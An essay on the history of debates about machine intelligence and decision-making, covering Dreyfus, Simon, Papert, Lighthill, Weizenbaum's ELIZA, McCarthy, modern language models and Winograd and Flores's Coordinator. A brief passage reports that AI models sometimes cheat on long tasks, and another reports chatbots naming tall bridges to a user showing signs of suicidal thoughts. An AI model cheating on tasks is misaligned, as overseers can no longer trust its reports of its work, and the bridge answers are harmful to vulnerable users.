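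This describes well how chess feels, but it is a weaker argument against search. The opponent has at most sixteen pieces, and checking whether each has a defender requires looking only at the current position. Players may switch to conscious counting simply because the process that spots weak pieces well is bad at working out what happens five moves later.

Dreyfus's case was stronger for language. He borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation. Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it. The text then says, "The box was in the pen." A reader knows at once that this is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out. He argued that engineers could not just give the computer an encyclopedia, because the facts people know are in some sense infinite. Dreyfus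 added that even if the list were finite, neither a person nor a machine could search all of it for every ambiguous word.

People also understand each other without exact meanings. "Stand near me" may mean a few inches to a child in a crowd and a mile to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. The phrase is precise enough because both listeners know what the speaker is trying to do.

### What Dreyfus saw in the GPS transcripts

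Dreyfus also read Newell and Simon's comparison between GPS and the engineering student, and thought the discrepancies were its most important result.

The student had considered both halves of rule 8 at once, while GPS took them in turn. Newell and Simon suggested that he might have gone through the same steps silently and reported the results together. Dreyfus thought the student had simply seen that the two halves of the expression played the same part. The student had also gone back to correct an earlier use of rule 6, which GPS could not do. Newell and Simon proposed giving the program "a little continuous hindsight". But a program that rechecked every past step at every stage would soon become very slow, so the student must have had some way of knowing which step to revisit. Dreyfus compared Newell and Simon to the astronomers who kept adding circles to Ptolemy's Earth-centred system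 when they should have given it up.

Dreyfus's best evidence came from a version of GPS that could plan. Newell, Shaw and Simon had divided the twelve rules of the logic exercises into eight "essential" ones, which make large changes to an expression, and four "inessential" ones, such as swapping *P* and *Q*. The program first solved a simplified problem that ignored the inessential differences, then used that solution as an outline for the full one. Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers had sorted the rules before the program started, and he thought this sorting was the step that took insight.

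He was right that a person had separated the essential from the inessential for GPS. A person also had to tell it which disk mattered most in the Tower of Hanoi. But he called this ability uniquely human, and a program could probably have sorted the logic rules itself. Swapping *P* and *Q* leaves the same symbols in the expression, while reducing *P* ∨ *P* to *P* removes two of them, and a computer can count symbols. It's much harder to see how a program would do the same for a business decision, where nobody knows in advance what to count.

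### Four assumptions

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, argued that researchers stayed optimistic because they took four things for granted.

| Assumption | What it holds | Dreyfus's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | The brain works in separate steps, with neurons acting as on/off switches | Neurons also seem to carry information in how fast they fire, which varies continuously |
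| Psychological | The mind handles bits of information by following formal rules | Rules can describe a process that does not follow them |
| Epistemological | People could in principle put everything they understand into formal rules | Somebody has to judge when and how each rule applies |
| Ontological | The world consists of facts that are independent of one another | What counts as a relevant fact depends on the situation and on what people want |

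Dreyfus used the planets to question the psychological assumption. An astronomer predicts their orbits by solving differential equations, but the planets don't solve equations as they move. In the same way, a program that reproduces a student's steps shows that rules can describe them, but not that the student has those rules in his head.

The objection to the epistemological assumption is that applying a rule requires further rules. The shopkeeper might have a rule to order extra light bulbs "when sales are unusual". She then needs a rule for what counts as unusual, and perhaps another for whether a street festival makes a difference. At some point she has to stop consulting rules and see what the situation requires.

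Dreyfus saw no reason in principle why engineers could not build an intelligent agent with a body, if its components were sufficiently like a person's. Anthony Oettinger, the Harvard computer scientist who wrote the preface, remarked that Dreyfus seemed to think computers were limited more by lacking a body than by lacking a mind.

He also added a qualification, which has become more important since, that even if the brain turned out to be digital, this would not help Simon's programme, because the brain might be a huge array of randomly connected neurons. A computer could simulate such a network, but the simulation would be "in no sense a heuristic program".

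### Papert's reply and a game of chess

Seymour Papert, an artificial intelligence researcher at MIT, was furious about Dreyfus's 1965 paper. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused him of getting nearly all his facts wrong and of treating the failure of one method as proof that every method would fail. For example, Dreyfus wrote about long lists as if a computer had to read them item by item. But a program can search an alphabetical list by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the item, and repeating, which takes about 20 checks for a million entries.

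Papert also rejected arguments based on how thinking feels. When he looked at a clear blue sky, he wrote, he saw no sign of the separate cells in his retina. We therefore learn little from introspection about how our brains work, and even less about how a machine would have to work to get the same result.

Papert's third complaint was that Dreyfus judged machines by a superhuman standard. Dreyfus had argued that the result of a horse race might depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, so a machine that leaves out such factors when betting will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that any person who isn't superhumanly well informed will also sometimes do worse than another person.

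Dreyfus had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and had twice told the story of a ten-year-old who beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 1960. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and it beat him easily. A computing newsletter printed the game under Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess. He protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. The claim was doubtful even for 1965, because his own paper quotes a description of two "passable amateur games" by a program from 1957.

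Papert thought the game left Dreyfus with a dilemma. Dreyfus had claimed that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do, and that chess lay beyond it. If Greenblatt's program did not count as crossing that limit, the limit lay beyond ordinary human competence, and researchers who hoped only to match ordinary people were not deluding themselves. If it did count, Dreyfus's evidence for where the limit lay was unreliable.

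One game against one weak player is little evidence of how strong the program was, and no evidence of how people play chess. Greenblatt's program substituted a routine written by people for zeroing in. The routine picked out plausible moves, and the program then counted out what followed from them. The game did show that a computer could reach an amateur's level by search, so Dreyfus could no longer argue that machines would fail at a task just because people do it by seeing the whole situation at once. Deep Blue later showed the same thing by beating the world champion.

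### Ten options and twenty steps

Search has a difficulty that does not depend on any theory of the mind. If a problem offers ten options at each step, there are 100 sequences of two steps and 10²⁰ sequences of twenty. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need about 3,200 years to check all the twenty-step sequences. A computer a thousand times faster would need about three years, but three more steps would bring the time back to 3,200 years.

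A heuristic that keeps only the two most promising options at each step leaves only about a million sequences, which the computer can check in a thousandth of a second. But if only one sequence solves the problem, and the heuristic keeps the right option 95 per cent of the time, the chance that the solution survives all twenty steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Dreyfus complained that every chess heuristic then known either threw out good moves or left the search growing out of control.

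He thought this growth put chess and checkers in different classes, and that programmers could handle only checkers. Papert replied that a checkers position allows about 7 legal moves and a chess position about 30, so looking six moves ahead means considering about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. With the effort it takes to look six moves ahead in chess, a program could look about ten moves ahead in checkers. This is a large difference, but one of degree, and it matters less as computers get faster.

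In Britain the argument affected research funding. The Science Research Council was the main funder of British university science. Its head, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow, for an outside opinion on artificial intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), Lighthill said he was describing how the subject looked to "a lay person after two months" of reading and discussion.

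He divided the field into three parts. He approved of advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters, and of computer models of the brain and behaviour. The third part, work on robots and general problem solving, was supposed to connect the other two, and he thought it had largely failed. A main reason he gave was that the number of possibilities to search grew so quickly with the size of the problem that methods that worked on small examples broke down on larger ones. The programs that did well relied on what people already knew about one particular kind of problem. He expected the two useful parts to develop separately.

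The council published the survey with comments by other scientists, in a volume by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973). The most prominent American reply came from John McCarthy of Stanford, who had named artificial intelligence. McCarthy objected in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill's three parts left out the field's main subject, the study of information and problem solving in general, apart from any practical use and from how brains do it. Anyone who leaves that out, McCarthy argued, will naturally see no purpose in the middle of the field. He conceded that progress had been only moderate.

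Lighthill was right that programs like GPS could manage only small problems without specific knowledge, as Ernst and Newell's eleven tasks had shown. But researchers already knew about this limit, since they had invented heuristics because complete search was impossible. How fast a search grows also depends on the method, not only on the problem. The Logic Theorist proved the theorem (*p* → ¬*p*) → ¬*p* by searching for a chain of steps, but the theorem contains a single letter, so anyone can check that it holds by trying two cases, *p* true and *p* false. The logician Hao Wang wrote a more systematic program that used no heuristics. In under five minutes, it proved all 52 theorems that Newell, Shaw and Simon had tried, of which the Logic Theorist had proved only 38. So the failure of one kind of search is weak evidence that a problem is beyond computers.

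### Problems that nobody can finish stating

Horst Rittel, who taught design, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, were both at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), they argued that public policy problems lack the clear test of success that checkers and logic exercises have. They called such policy problems "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil.

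For example, a city may want to reduce poverty. Officials who blame low wages will look at employment, while those who blame poor schooling will look at education, and then perhaps at the housing policy that determines which children attend which schools. Each statement of the problem already contains a solution, so the officials can't first define the problem and then solve it. The work also has no definite end, so they stop when they run out of money, time or patience.

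Rittel and Webber also stressed that planners can't experiment freely. A chess program can try a million moves before it makes one, but a city has to demolish houses to find out how a new motorway works. People affected by the plan will judge it differently, according to their interests and values, and no formula determines whose judgement counts.

Simon published a paper on the same subject that year and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In his 1957 banquet speech, he had treated well-structured and ill-structured problems as two separate kinds, but *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) argued that there was no real boundary between them. He listed what people usually expect of a well-structured problem: a definite test for solutions, a way to describe every situation and move that might come up, and an accurate account of how actions affect the world, all with a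 feasible amount of computing.

Simon then showed that even problems in logic and chess are not fully well structured. Someone trying to prove a theorem may think of an analogy with another proof that was not part of the problem as given. In chess a best move exists in principle, but nobody can calculate it, so a program maximises a rough score, and the opponent's replies show how good that score was. Simon wrote that it was hardly an exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has prepared for a problem solver.

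### An architect designs a house

Simon's main example was an architect with a new commission. The client tells her the size of the family and the budget, but she doesn't yet have a test for a good design or a complete list of possible materials, which might include ice or camel hides.

In Simon's example, an architect asked to design a house first recalls what she must settle early, such as the shape of the plot, the number of floors and the type of frame. She divides the house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into supports, roofing, outer walls and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and electricity. When she gets to the heating, she remembers or looks up what a heating system has to do, which here is to keep the house at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is −5 outside.

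She now has a small, well-structured problem. Suppose the walls and roof cover 4,000 square feet, and each square foot loses 0.1 units of heat an hour for every degree of difference between inside and outside. At a difference of 75 degrees, the house needs 4,000 × 0.1 × 75 = 30,000 units an hour, and she can choose a boiler from a catalogue.

Later she works on the living room and decides she wants 500 square feet of glass for the view. Per square foot, glass loses heat eleven times as fast as the other 3,500 square feet. The glass now loses 41,250 units an hour and the rest loses 26,250, for a total of 67,500. If she notices, she has to change the boiler, the glass or the budget. Simon admitted that architects sometimes don't notice, because they have forgotten the reasons for an earlier decision. Many of Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs leaked, which he presumably did not intend.

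Simon concluded that a machine could work in the same way if it combined a problem solver like GPS with a large memory. The problem solver would always work on a small, clear problem, while the memory would recognise features of the current situation and bring up new requirements, subgoals and options. The problem would be well structured at any given moment but ill structured as a whole. He supported this with an account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. About fourteen departments each contributed a part they understood, and a conference resolved the conflicts.

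This is a convincing account of how people make progress on a vague problem. It also partly answers Dreyfus's complaint that programmers did all the structuring, because Simon and a colleague, John Hayes, had just built a program that could read a simple puzzle in English and set it up for a solver like GPS. But no machine had designed a house this way. Simon pointed to parts of older programs that worked similarly, but conceded that they lacked the very large memory his proposal depended on.

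Simon's examples also leave out the disagreement over goals that made Rittel and Webber's problems wicked. The architect has one client, who can look at the drawings and say that she likes them. The Admiralty had Sea Lords who decided what kind of ship they wanted. When drivers want a motorway and residents want to keep their homes, a better memory will bring up more options and objections for the planner, but it won't settle which group should give way. Simon gave good reasons to think that a machine could start work before anyone had fixed the goal, but he did not show how it could finish when people disagree about the goal.

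### Intuition as recognition

Henry Mintzberg, a management professor at McGill University, spent a week with each of five chief executives and found that half of their activities lasted less than nine minutes. They relied on conversation and quick impressions much more than on reports. Their work looked very different from Simon's picture of a manager who gathers intelligence, designs possible actions and then chooses one. In his *Review of the "New Science of Management Decision"*, Mintzberg (1977) criticised Simon for leaving out intuition. The review followed an exchange of letters between the two men, and Mintzberg later described it as the beginning of his doubts about Simon's view of the subject.

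Simon agreed that managers use intuition, but he thought it could be explained as recognition. His evidence came from chess experiments, published in 1973, in which he and William Chase showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to set it up from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Masters therefore rely on recognising familiar groups of pieces, not on better memory in general, and Simon estimated that they know tens of thousands of these groups. Seeing a familiar group also brings a suitable move to mind, often before the player can say why. In the same way, a manager who has seen many late deliveries may sense from a single phone call that a supplier is in trouble.

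Simon and Dreyfus both thought that an expert notices what matters without a long search, but they disagreed about what noticing consists of. Simon's 1973 paper sketched a chess program in which each familiar pattern is a rule for considering a certain move when a certain arrangement of pieces is on the board. Dreyfus denied that people recognise things by testing for features on a list. Simon's version also had a practical problem, since nobody could write out tens of thousands of such rules, least of all experts who don't know what they are recognising.

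The chess experiment tested memory for positions, so it supports Simon's explanation of managers only indirectly. A chess player also finds out within hours whether she won, while an executive may wait years to learn whether a merger was wise, and may never know what would have happened without it. Recognition explains quick responses to familiar situations well, but it explains less well how a manager thinks of something nobody has tried, which was part of what Mintzberg meant by intuition.

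### Machines that learn what nobody wrote down

By the 1980s some researchers had turned to simulated networks of neurons, which learn from examples. In *Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart contrasted this school with Newell and Simon's, which treated intelligence as problem solving and used logic. The network researchers treated it as learning and used statistics. The brothers preferred the network approach but doubted that it would get far either. They thought a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and had something like a human body.

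Today's language models are networks of this kind. Engineers train them to predict text by adjusting billions of numbers, without writing any rules about the sizes of toy boxes and pens, and the models routinely handle sentences like Bar-Hillel's. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, with proofs written in ordinary language. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), by Anian Ruoss and colleagues at the same company, reported that a network had reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people without looking ahead. The network had learned from ten million games in which a conventional search program had scored the moves. It chooses its own moves by something very like zeroing in, without counting out.

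These results refute Dreyfus's 1965 claim that significant progress on such activities would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", since the new systems run on digital computers. The results are also strong evidence against the idea that a machine needs a body before it can use language sensibly.

Dreyfus was wrong about what digital computers could do, but he was largely right that they would not do it by following written rules. Researchers spent decades trying to put common sense into explicit rules and facts, and the machines that finally used language well had learned from examples. A network does follow rules, as a defender of Simon could point out, since every step in it is an exact multiplication or addition. But those rules are not about pens or rooks, and an expert could not have dictated them. Dreyfus had allowed for this case in 1972, when he wrote that a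 computer might simulate a network of neurons without running a heuristic program.

Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, proposed that a physical symbol system, meaning a machine that stores and manipulates symbols standing for things, has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They presented this as a hypothesis that could be false and that evidence could count against. Language models are consistent with the claim that such systems are sufficient, because the models run on general-purpose computers. The claim that such systems are necessary looks weaker. It requires any intelligent system to turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system, and researchers who study the inside of trained networks have found patterns that correspond to concepts but nothing like GPS's lists of operators.

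Simon's account of ill-structured problems has held up better than his programs. He said the programs lacked a very large memory that could bring up relevant knowledge at the right moment, and a trained language model provides roughly that. He expected designers to choose a simple, uniform format for storing the knowledge, but that did not happen. Many current systems also alternate between recognition and step-by-step work, as the architect in his account did.

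Learned judgement has reduced the growth of search that worried Lighthill, but a related difficulty remains because errors accumulate over long tasks. A model that picks the right option 99.9 per cent of the time will complete twenty steps without a mistake in 98 per cent of attempts, but a thousand steps in only 37 per cent, unless something catches its errors. METR roughly estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol completes 11-hour tasks without cheating about half the time. This is progress, but a manager would still have to check a day's work.

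Written rules are useful because people can inspect them and a machine can apply them the same way every time. In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let staff talk it into discounts. By December, when Anthropic reported on the project again, the shop had newer models and better tools and had mostly stopped losing money. A written procedure also helped by requiring the model to look up an item's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. This is one company's account of its own product, but it suggests that rules can make learned judgement more reliable even when they can't replace it.

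Better models do little to answer Rittel and Webber's criticism. A model can now describe a city's traffic problem in ten ways and list the objections to each plan. That would help any planning committee, but the drivers and the residents would still want different things.

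## Whether a machine should decide even when it can

The drivers and the residents could agree to let a machine settle their quarrel and accept its decision. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought people should refuse to do this with some decisions, however capable the machine became. His concern began with a program he had written. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that he saw no way to set a limit on a computer's intelligence, but he argued that computers ought not to judge criminals or treat psychiatric patients, even if they sometimes reached the right answer.

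### A program that turned statements into questions

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that could hold a typed conversation in English. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without losing credibility. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" will assume the therapist has a reason for asking.

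ELIZA looked for keywords in each sentence and applied a rule attached to the one with the highest rank.

| Step | What ELIZA does with "It seems that you hate me" |
|---|---|
| Find a keyword | Picks out "you" |
| Split the sentence | "It seems that", "you", "hate", "me" |
| Fill in a stored reply | "What makes you think I", then the third piece, then "you" |
| Print the result | "What makes you think I hate you" |

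Weizenbaum's ranking of keywords made some of ELIZA's replies seem perceptive. He ranked "everybody" above "I" because people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind. Given "I know everybody laughed at me", ELIZA could therefore print "Who in particular are you thinking of?", though nothing in the program represented what hatred or laughter is. If it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark.

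Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with his program. His secretary had watched him write it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he proposed recording the conversations, people accused him of spying on their private thoughts. He concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*).

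These anecdotes show that people confided in ELIZA, but not that they were deluded. The secretary knew she was typing to a program. Berry also quotes a suggestion that a session printed on paper may have felt something like a diary, and people confide in diaries without thinking the paper understands them.

Some psychiatrists saw a use for programs like ELIZA. Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966), in *A computer method of psychotherapy*, described a similar program and hoped it could help hospitals short of therapists. They thought one computer system might treat several hundred patients an hour. This proposal alarmed Weizenbaum more than the behaviour of ELIZA's users. He had expected a psychiatrist to think that helping someone required understanding their problems.

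### Weizenbaum's arguments

Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, a calculation that a programmer can write down, from choosing, which draws on a person's values and experience. Suppose a woman has to choose between a job abroad and staying near her sick father. If she scores the job at 60 points and time with her father at 75, a calculator can show that staying scores higher. But she can't look up the 75 anywhere, and settling on it is most of the choice.

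A program with data on thousands of similar people might correctly predict that she would stay. She would still not have to accept that prediction as her choice, because she might want to work out for herself what she owed her father. A shopkeeper who lets a machine order light bulbs gives up nothing comparable. The distinction therefore matters most when making the choice is itself important to someone, but it gives no way to identify those cases.

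Weizenbaum's argument about shared human life concerned what a machine could know. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he wrote that a computer might learn from experience, but that its experience would differ from that of growing up as a human being, so its intelligence would remain alien to some human affairs. A judge who has been frightened or ashamed can draw on that experience to understand a defendant in a way a machine cannot.

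McCarthy, the Stanford researcher who had answered Lighthill, replied that people who are both deaf and blind can develop views of the world much like everyone else's. Their example shows that a mind can manage without some of the usual information, but the comparison is imperfect because they still have human bodies and grow up among other people. Language models have since learned a great deal about human life from text alone, which also makes Weizenbaum's claim harder to defend as a claim about knowledge.

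Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, took a narrower view in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976). He thought a computer without a shared culture would be unsuitable as a judge or psychiatrist, but he considered this a technical judgement, not a moral one. He held that the objection would no longer apply if engineers solved the problem.

Weizenbaum also worried about what machine therapy would do to patients. He wrote that surgeons have to distance themselves from the people they cut, and that many eventually see everyone as an object. He feared that patients treated by a computer would come to see themselves as objects too. When McCarthy asked what could be wrong with machine therapy if it cured people, Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, while doing terrible harm.

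Weizenbaum had made his argument about responsibility earlier, in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), which contrasted two kinds of program. Dendral, which did chemistry, and Mathlab, which did mathematics, rested on explicit theories. Unless the program contained an error, a user who disputed Mathlab's answer was disputing a mathematical theory. The other kind were "enormous patchworks of programming techniques" that the military and the government relied on, such as the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. Nobody could trace their results to a theory, so nobody had a basis for challenging them. Weizenbaum concluded that no human was "any longer responsible for 'what the machine says'".

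His book gives an example from the secret American bombing of Cambodia. Pentagon computers had produced false records that placed the raids elsewhere. When the deception came out in 1973, Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said it was unfortunate that "we had to become slaves to these damned computers". But officers had arranged the false reports, so somebody was clearly responsible. The case instead supports the point Wiener had made with his firing squad, that people can use a machine to avoid responsibility.

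### If the answers are correct

Weizenbaum objected to computers judging cases even when they reached the right decision. Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, quotes the central passage, where Weizenbaum allows that a computer might sometimes judge a case rightly, though "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Weizenbaum added that since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

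These two statements support different policies. "Always and necessarily" would rule out computer judges permanently, while "now" would rule them out only until somebody made a wise computer. Weizenbaum seems to have meant the permanent version, but the temporary one is easier to defend.

If the machine's answers are correct, the claim that it knows too little about human life to judge well is no longer a strong objection. The argument from choosing still applies where people value making the choice themselves. The fear about patients' self-image could also remain valid, because a treatment can relieve depression and still change how people see themselves, though someone would have to show that it does. The argument about responsibility is weakened least, because defendants sentenced by a program that nobody can explain cannot find out whether their sentences are right or wrong.

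At a conference near Vienna in 1979, Weizenbaum offered a simpler rule: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do." In *Against the Power of Computers and the Destruction of Reason* (2023), Fuchs-Kittowski, who led the working group where Weizenbaum said this, calls the rule a minimal moral imperative and applies it to armed drones. The rule does not cover judging or therapy, because people ought to do both. McCarthy had already accepted roughly the same rule in 1976, so it does not resolve their real disagreement.

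### McCarthy and the harm of doing without

McCarthy reviewed Weizenbaum's book in 1976 under the title *An Unreasonable Book* and called it "moralistic and incoherent". Weizenbaum had described some computer projects as obscene, including any that replaced "a human function that involves interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". McCarthy thought a term this vague would let officials or activists stop whatever research they disliked, and he warned that vehement, vague moralising "invites authoritarian abuse".

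*Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) asks how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not being guilty of obscenity. The question is fair, because Weizenbaum gave no procedure for deciding which parts of a job that involves respect and understanding a machine may do. Nursing is such a job, but few people object to a machine that monitors a patient's pulse.

McCarthy also objected to blaming rationality for bad decisions. If someone put wrong assumptions into a program and got wrong answers, he wanted to criticise the assumptions. He thought research on psychotherapy programs was premature and said he would not support any existing one. But he asked whether it could be immoral to build one if researchers took the precautions customary in medicine and tested its benefits and side effects.

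Two other reviewers had worked on Dendral, the program that Weizenbaum had praised. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, welcomed the book as a challenge to sharpen moral criteria. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, argued that when programs are too complex to understand, people have to validate them by experience. Medicine often works this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieved pain.

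This comparison with medicine shows a harm that Weizenbaum largely passed over. If a tested program helped people who would otherwise see nobody, banning it would hurt them. A shortage of therapists had prompted Colby's proposal. Someone who objects to machine therapy has to compare it with what patients would actually get, which may be a long wait.

Weizenbaum warned that governments would use automatic speech recognition to listen in on conversations. In his response to McCarthy, he cited a 1975 newspaper report that the National Security Agency was already using computers to sort intercepted messages. In 2015 Dan Froomkin reported in *The Intercept*, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the agency was converting recorded speech into searchable text. Weizenbaum's forecast was right, but speech recognition also lets people who can't use a keyboard write, and lets deaf people follow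 a conversation through live captions. Abandoning the research would have deprived them of these benefits.

Researchers have run the kind of test that McCarthy wanted. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz and colleagues gave 106 adults a therapy program called Therabot for four weeks and put 104 others on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by about 6 points with Therabot and by less than 3 on the waiting list. Participants rated their relationship with the program about as highly as outpatients typically rate theirs with a therapist. The trial is good evidence that such a program can be better than nothing for a few weeks, but it did not compare Therabot with human therapists, and staff monitored the conversations for signs of danger.

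Jared Moore and colleagues, in *Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs from Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers* (2025), tested several general models and commercial therapy chatbots. When a user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges, a possible sign of suicidal thoughts, some named bridges. Better training might fix this, as McCarthy would have expected. Moore and colleagues also made an argument closer to Weizenbaum's, that therapy depends on a relationship with someone who has an identity and something at stake.

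In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy but allowed licensed therapists to use it for administrative work. Weizenbaum would presumably have approved. The evidence so far supports restricting untested products more than it supports excluding a program that had passed careful trials, especially where the alternative is no treatment.

### A sentence of thirty months

Weizenbaum's book describes a debate in which McCarthy asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". In his review of the book, McCarthy stood by this answer, provided the question was about what we could *eventually* tell a computer.

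Suppose a judge has to sentence a 24-year-old man for burglary. A program compares the man's record with several thousand earlier cases and recommends 30 months in prison. Without the program, one judge in the same court would probably give him 20 months and another 50.

Under McCarthy's approach, the court could test the program by using it for half of its burglary cases, chosen at random, and comparing the results after a few years. If similar offenders received more similar sentences and reoffending did not rise, the court would have a strong reason to keep the program. Weizenbaum wrote as if the alternative were a wise judge, but defendants get whichever judge is on duty, and refusing to use the program would mean that some men served an extra 20 months because of that chance assignment.

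The test assumes that the court knows what a good sentence is. The court can count new crimes, but a sentence is also supposed to fit the offence, express the community's disapproval, and sometimes show mercy. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal, with varying details, that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. Precedent strongly influenced the model's rulings, while how sympathetic the defendant was did not. The opposite was true of the judges. Posner and Saran changed the model's instructions to try to make it behave more like the judges, but this didn't work.

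GPT-4o is no longer a leading model, and an appeal differs from a sentencing hearing, but the result still shows why it is hard to say which decisions are correct. People who think judges should follow precedent will say the model did better, while those who think mercy belongs in court will prefer what the judges did. More accurate prediction can't settle this, because they disagree about what the program should predict.

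Suppose the burglar tells the court that he looks after his disabled mother. The program has no entry for this. The judge can reduce the sentence to 18 months and say why, and the prosecutor can appeal if the reason seems bad. If the judge keeps to 30 months, she should also be able to give a reason of her own, because the man can't argue against "the program recommended it".

Requiring a judge to approve a program's recommended sentences is a safeguard only if she considers each recommendation. If she follows 98 out of 100, the program may be very good or she may have stopped thinking. The court could find out by giving her 20 practice files in which the program had used the wrong person's criminal record. Catching 18 of the errors would show that her signature was a real check, but if she caught only three, the program would in practice be setting the sentences, whatever the law said about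 who was responsible.

In this case McCarthy has the better argument for letting judges see a recommendation, because Weizenbaum gave no reason to think judges decide better without one. But Weizenbaum's argument against letting the program impose the sentence is stronger, because the state is taking two and a half years of a man's life, and he is entitled to hear the reasons from a judge who can change her mind and whom a higher court can overrule.

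### Seeing a problem and making a promise

Terry Winograd of Stanford had become famous for SHRDLU, a program that followed English instructions about toy blocks. In 1976 McCarthy listed Winograd's approach to language among the topics he wanted to debate with Weizenbaum. Winograd turned against much of that approach in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), written with Fernando Flores, the engineer who had invited Beer to Chile. After three years in prison, Flores had moved to California and studied philosophy.

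Winograd and Flores thought Simon was wrong to describe decision-making as a search for a good enough option, because most of the work happens before there are any options to search. One of their examples is a commuter whose old car keeps giving trouble. A program could rank new cars by price and reliability. But the commuter might also have the old one repaired, take the bus, share a ride or look for work closer to home. Which of these he thinks of depends on how he sees the trouble, and that depends on his habits, his friends and what he cares about.

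Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores took the term "breakdown" from the philosopher Martin Heidegger for the moment when something people had taken for granted stops working and so becomes noticeable. A commuter doesn't think about his car until it won't start. A programmer has to anticipate the breakdowns and list the options in advance, so a user who relies on the program may never consider any others.

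Simon had partly covered this with his intelligence phase and with the architect who kept discovering new requirements. He would have said that the commuter's memory brings the bus to mind. That reasonably explains how one person thinks of an option, but it leaves out the other half of Winograd and Flores's argument, which concerned what people do with each other.

Winograd and Flores described an organisation as a network of commitments, which people create by speaking. For example, a manager can decide that a product will go on sale in March, but nothing will happen until an engineer promises to finish the design and a supplier promises the parts. They drew on the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who had pointed out that saying "I promise" makes a promise rather than describing one. Winograd and Flores argued that a computer can print the words but can't make a commitment, because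 it can't be held to one. They concluded that designers should build tools to help people keep track of their promises to one another.

### The Coordinator

Flores's company, Action Technologies, sold such a tool in the 1980s, an email program called The Coordinator. It asked users to say what kind of message they were sending, such as a request or an offer, and then showed the recipient the possible replies.

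| Move | What is still open |
|---|---|
| Ana requests the estimate by Friday | Ben can promise it, decline or make a counteroffer |
| Ben offers Monday instead | Ana can accept, refuse or propose another day |
| Ana accepts | Ben owes her the estimate on Monday |
| Ben reports that it is finished | Ana has to say whether she is satisfied |
| Ana says she is satisfied | Nothing |

The software recorded dates and listed everyone's unfinished promises. It didn't read the text of the messages or judge whether Monday was reasonable. It was an unusual kind of decision support because it recommended nothing and left every choice to Ana and Ben.

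Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, objected in *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1994) that the Coordinator's categories served to discipline the people who used them. In ordinary conversation, Ben might write "I'll see what I can do", and he and his reader would both understand that he would try. The Coordinator pushed him to label this as a promise or a refusal. If he chose "promise", his employer would have a dated record of it. Suchman argued that the designers had treated their theory of speech as a neutral description, although it gave managers a new way to monitor and control people's work.

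The menu also offered the same replies to people in different positions. If Ana is Ben's boss, he may not feel free to press "decline". Christine Bullen and John Bennett interviewed users of several such products for *Learning from User Experience with Groupware* (1990) and found that people often ignored the Coordinator's special features and used it as ordinary email.

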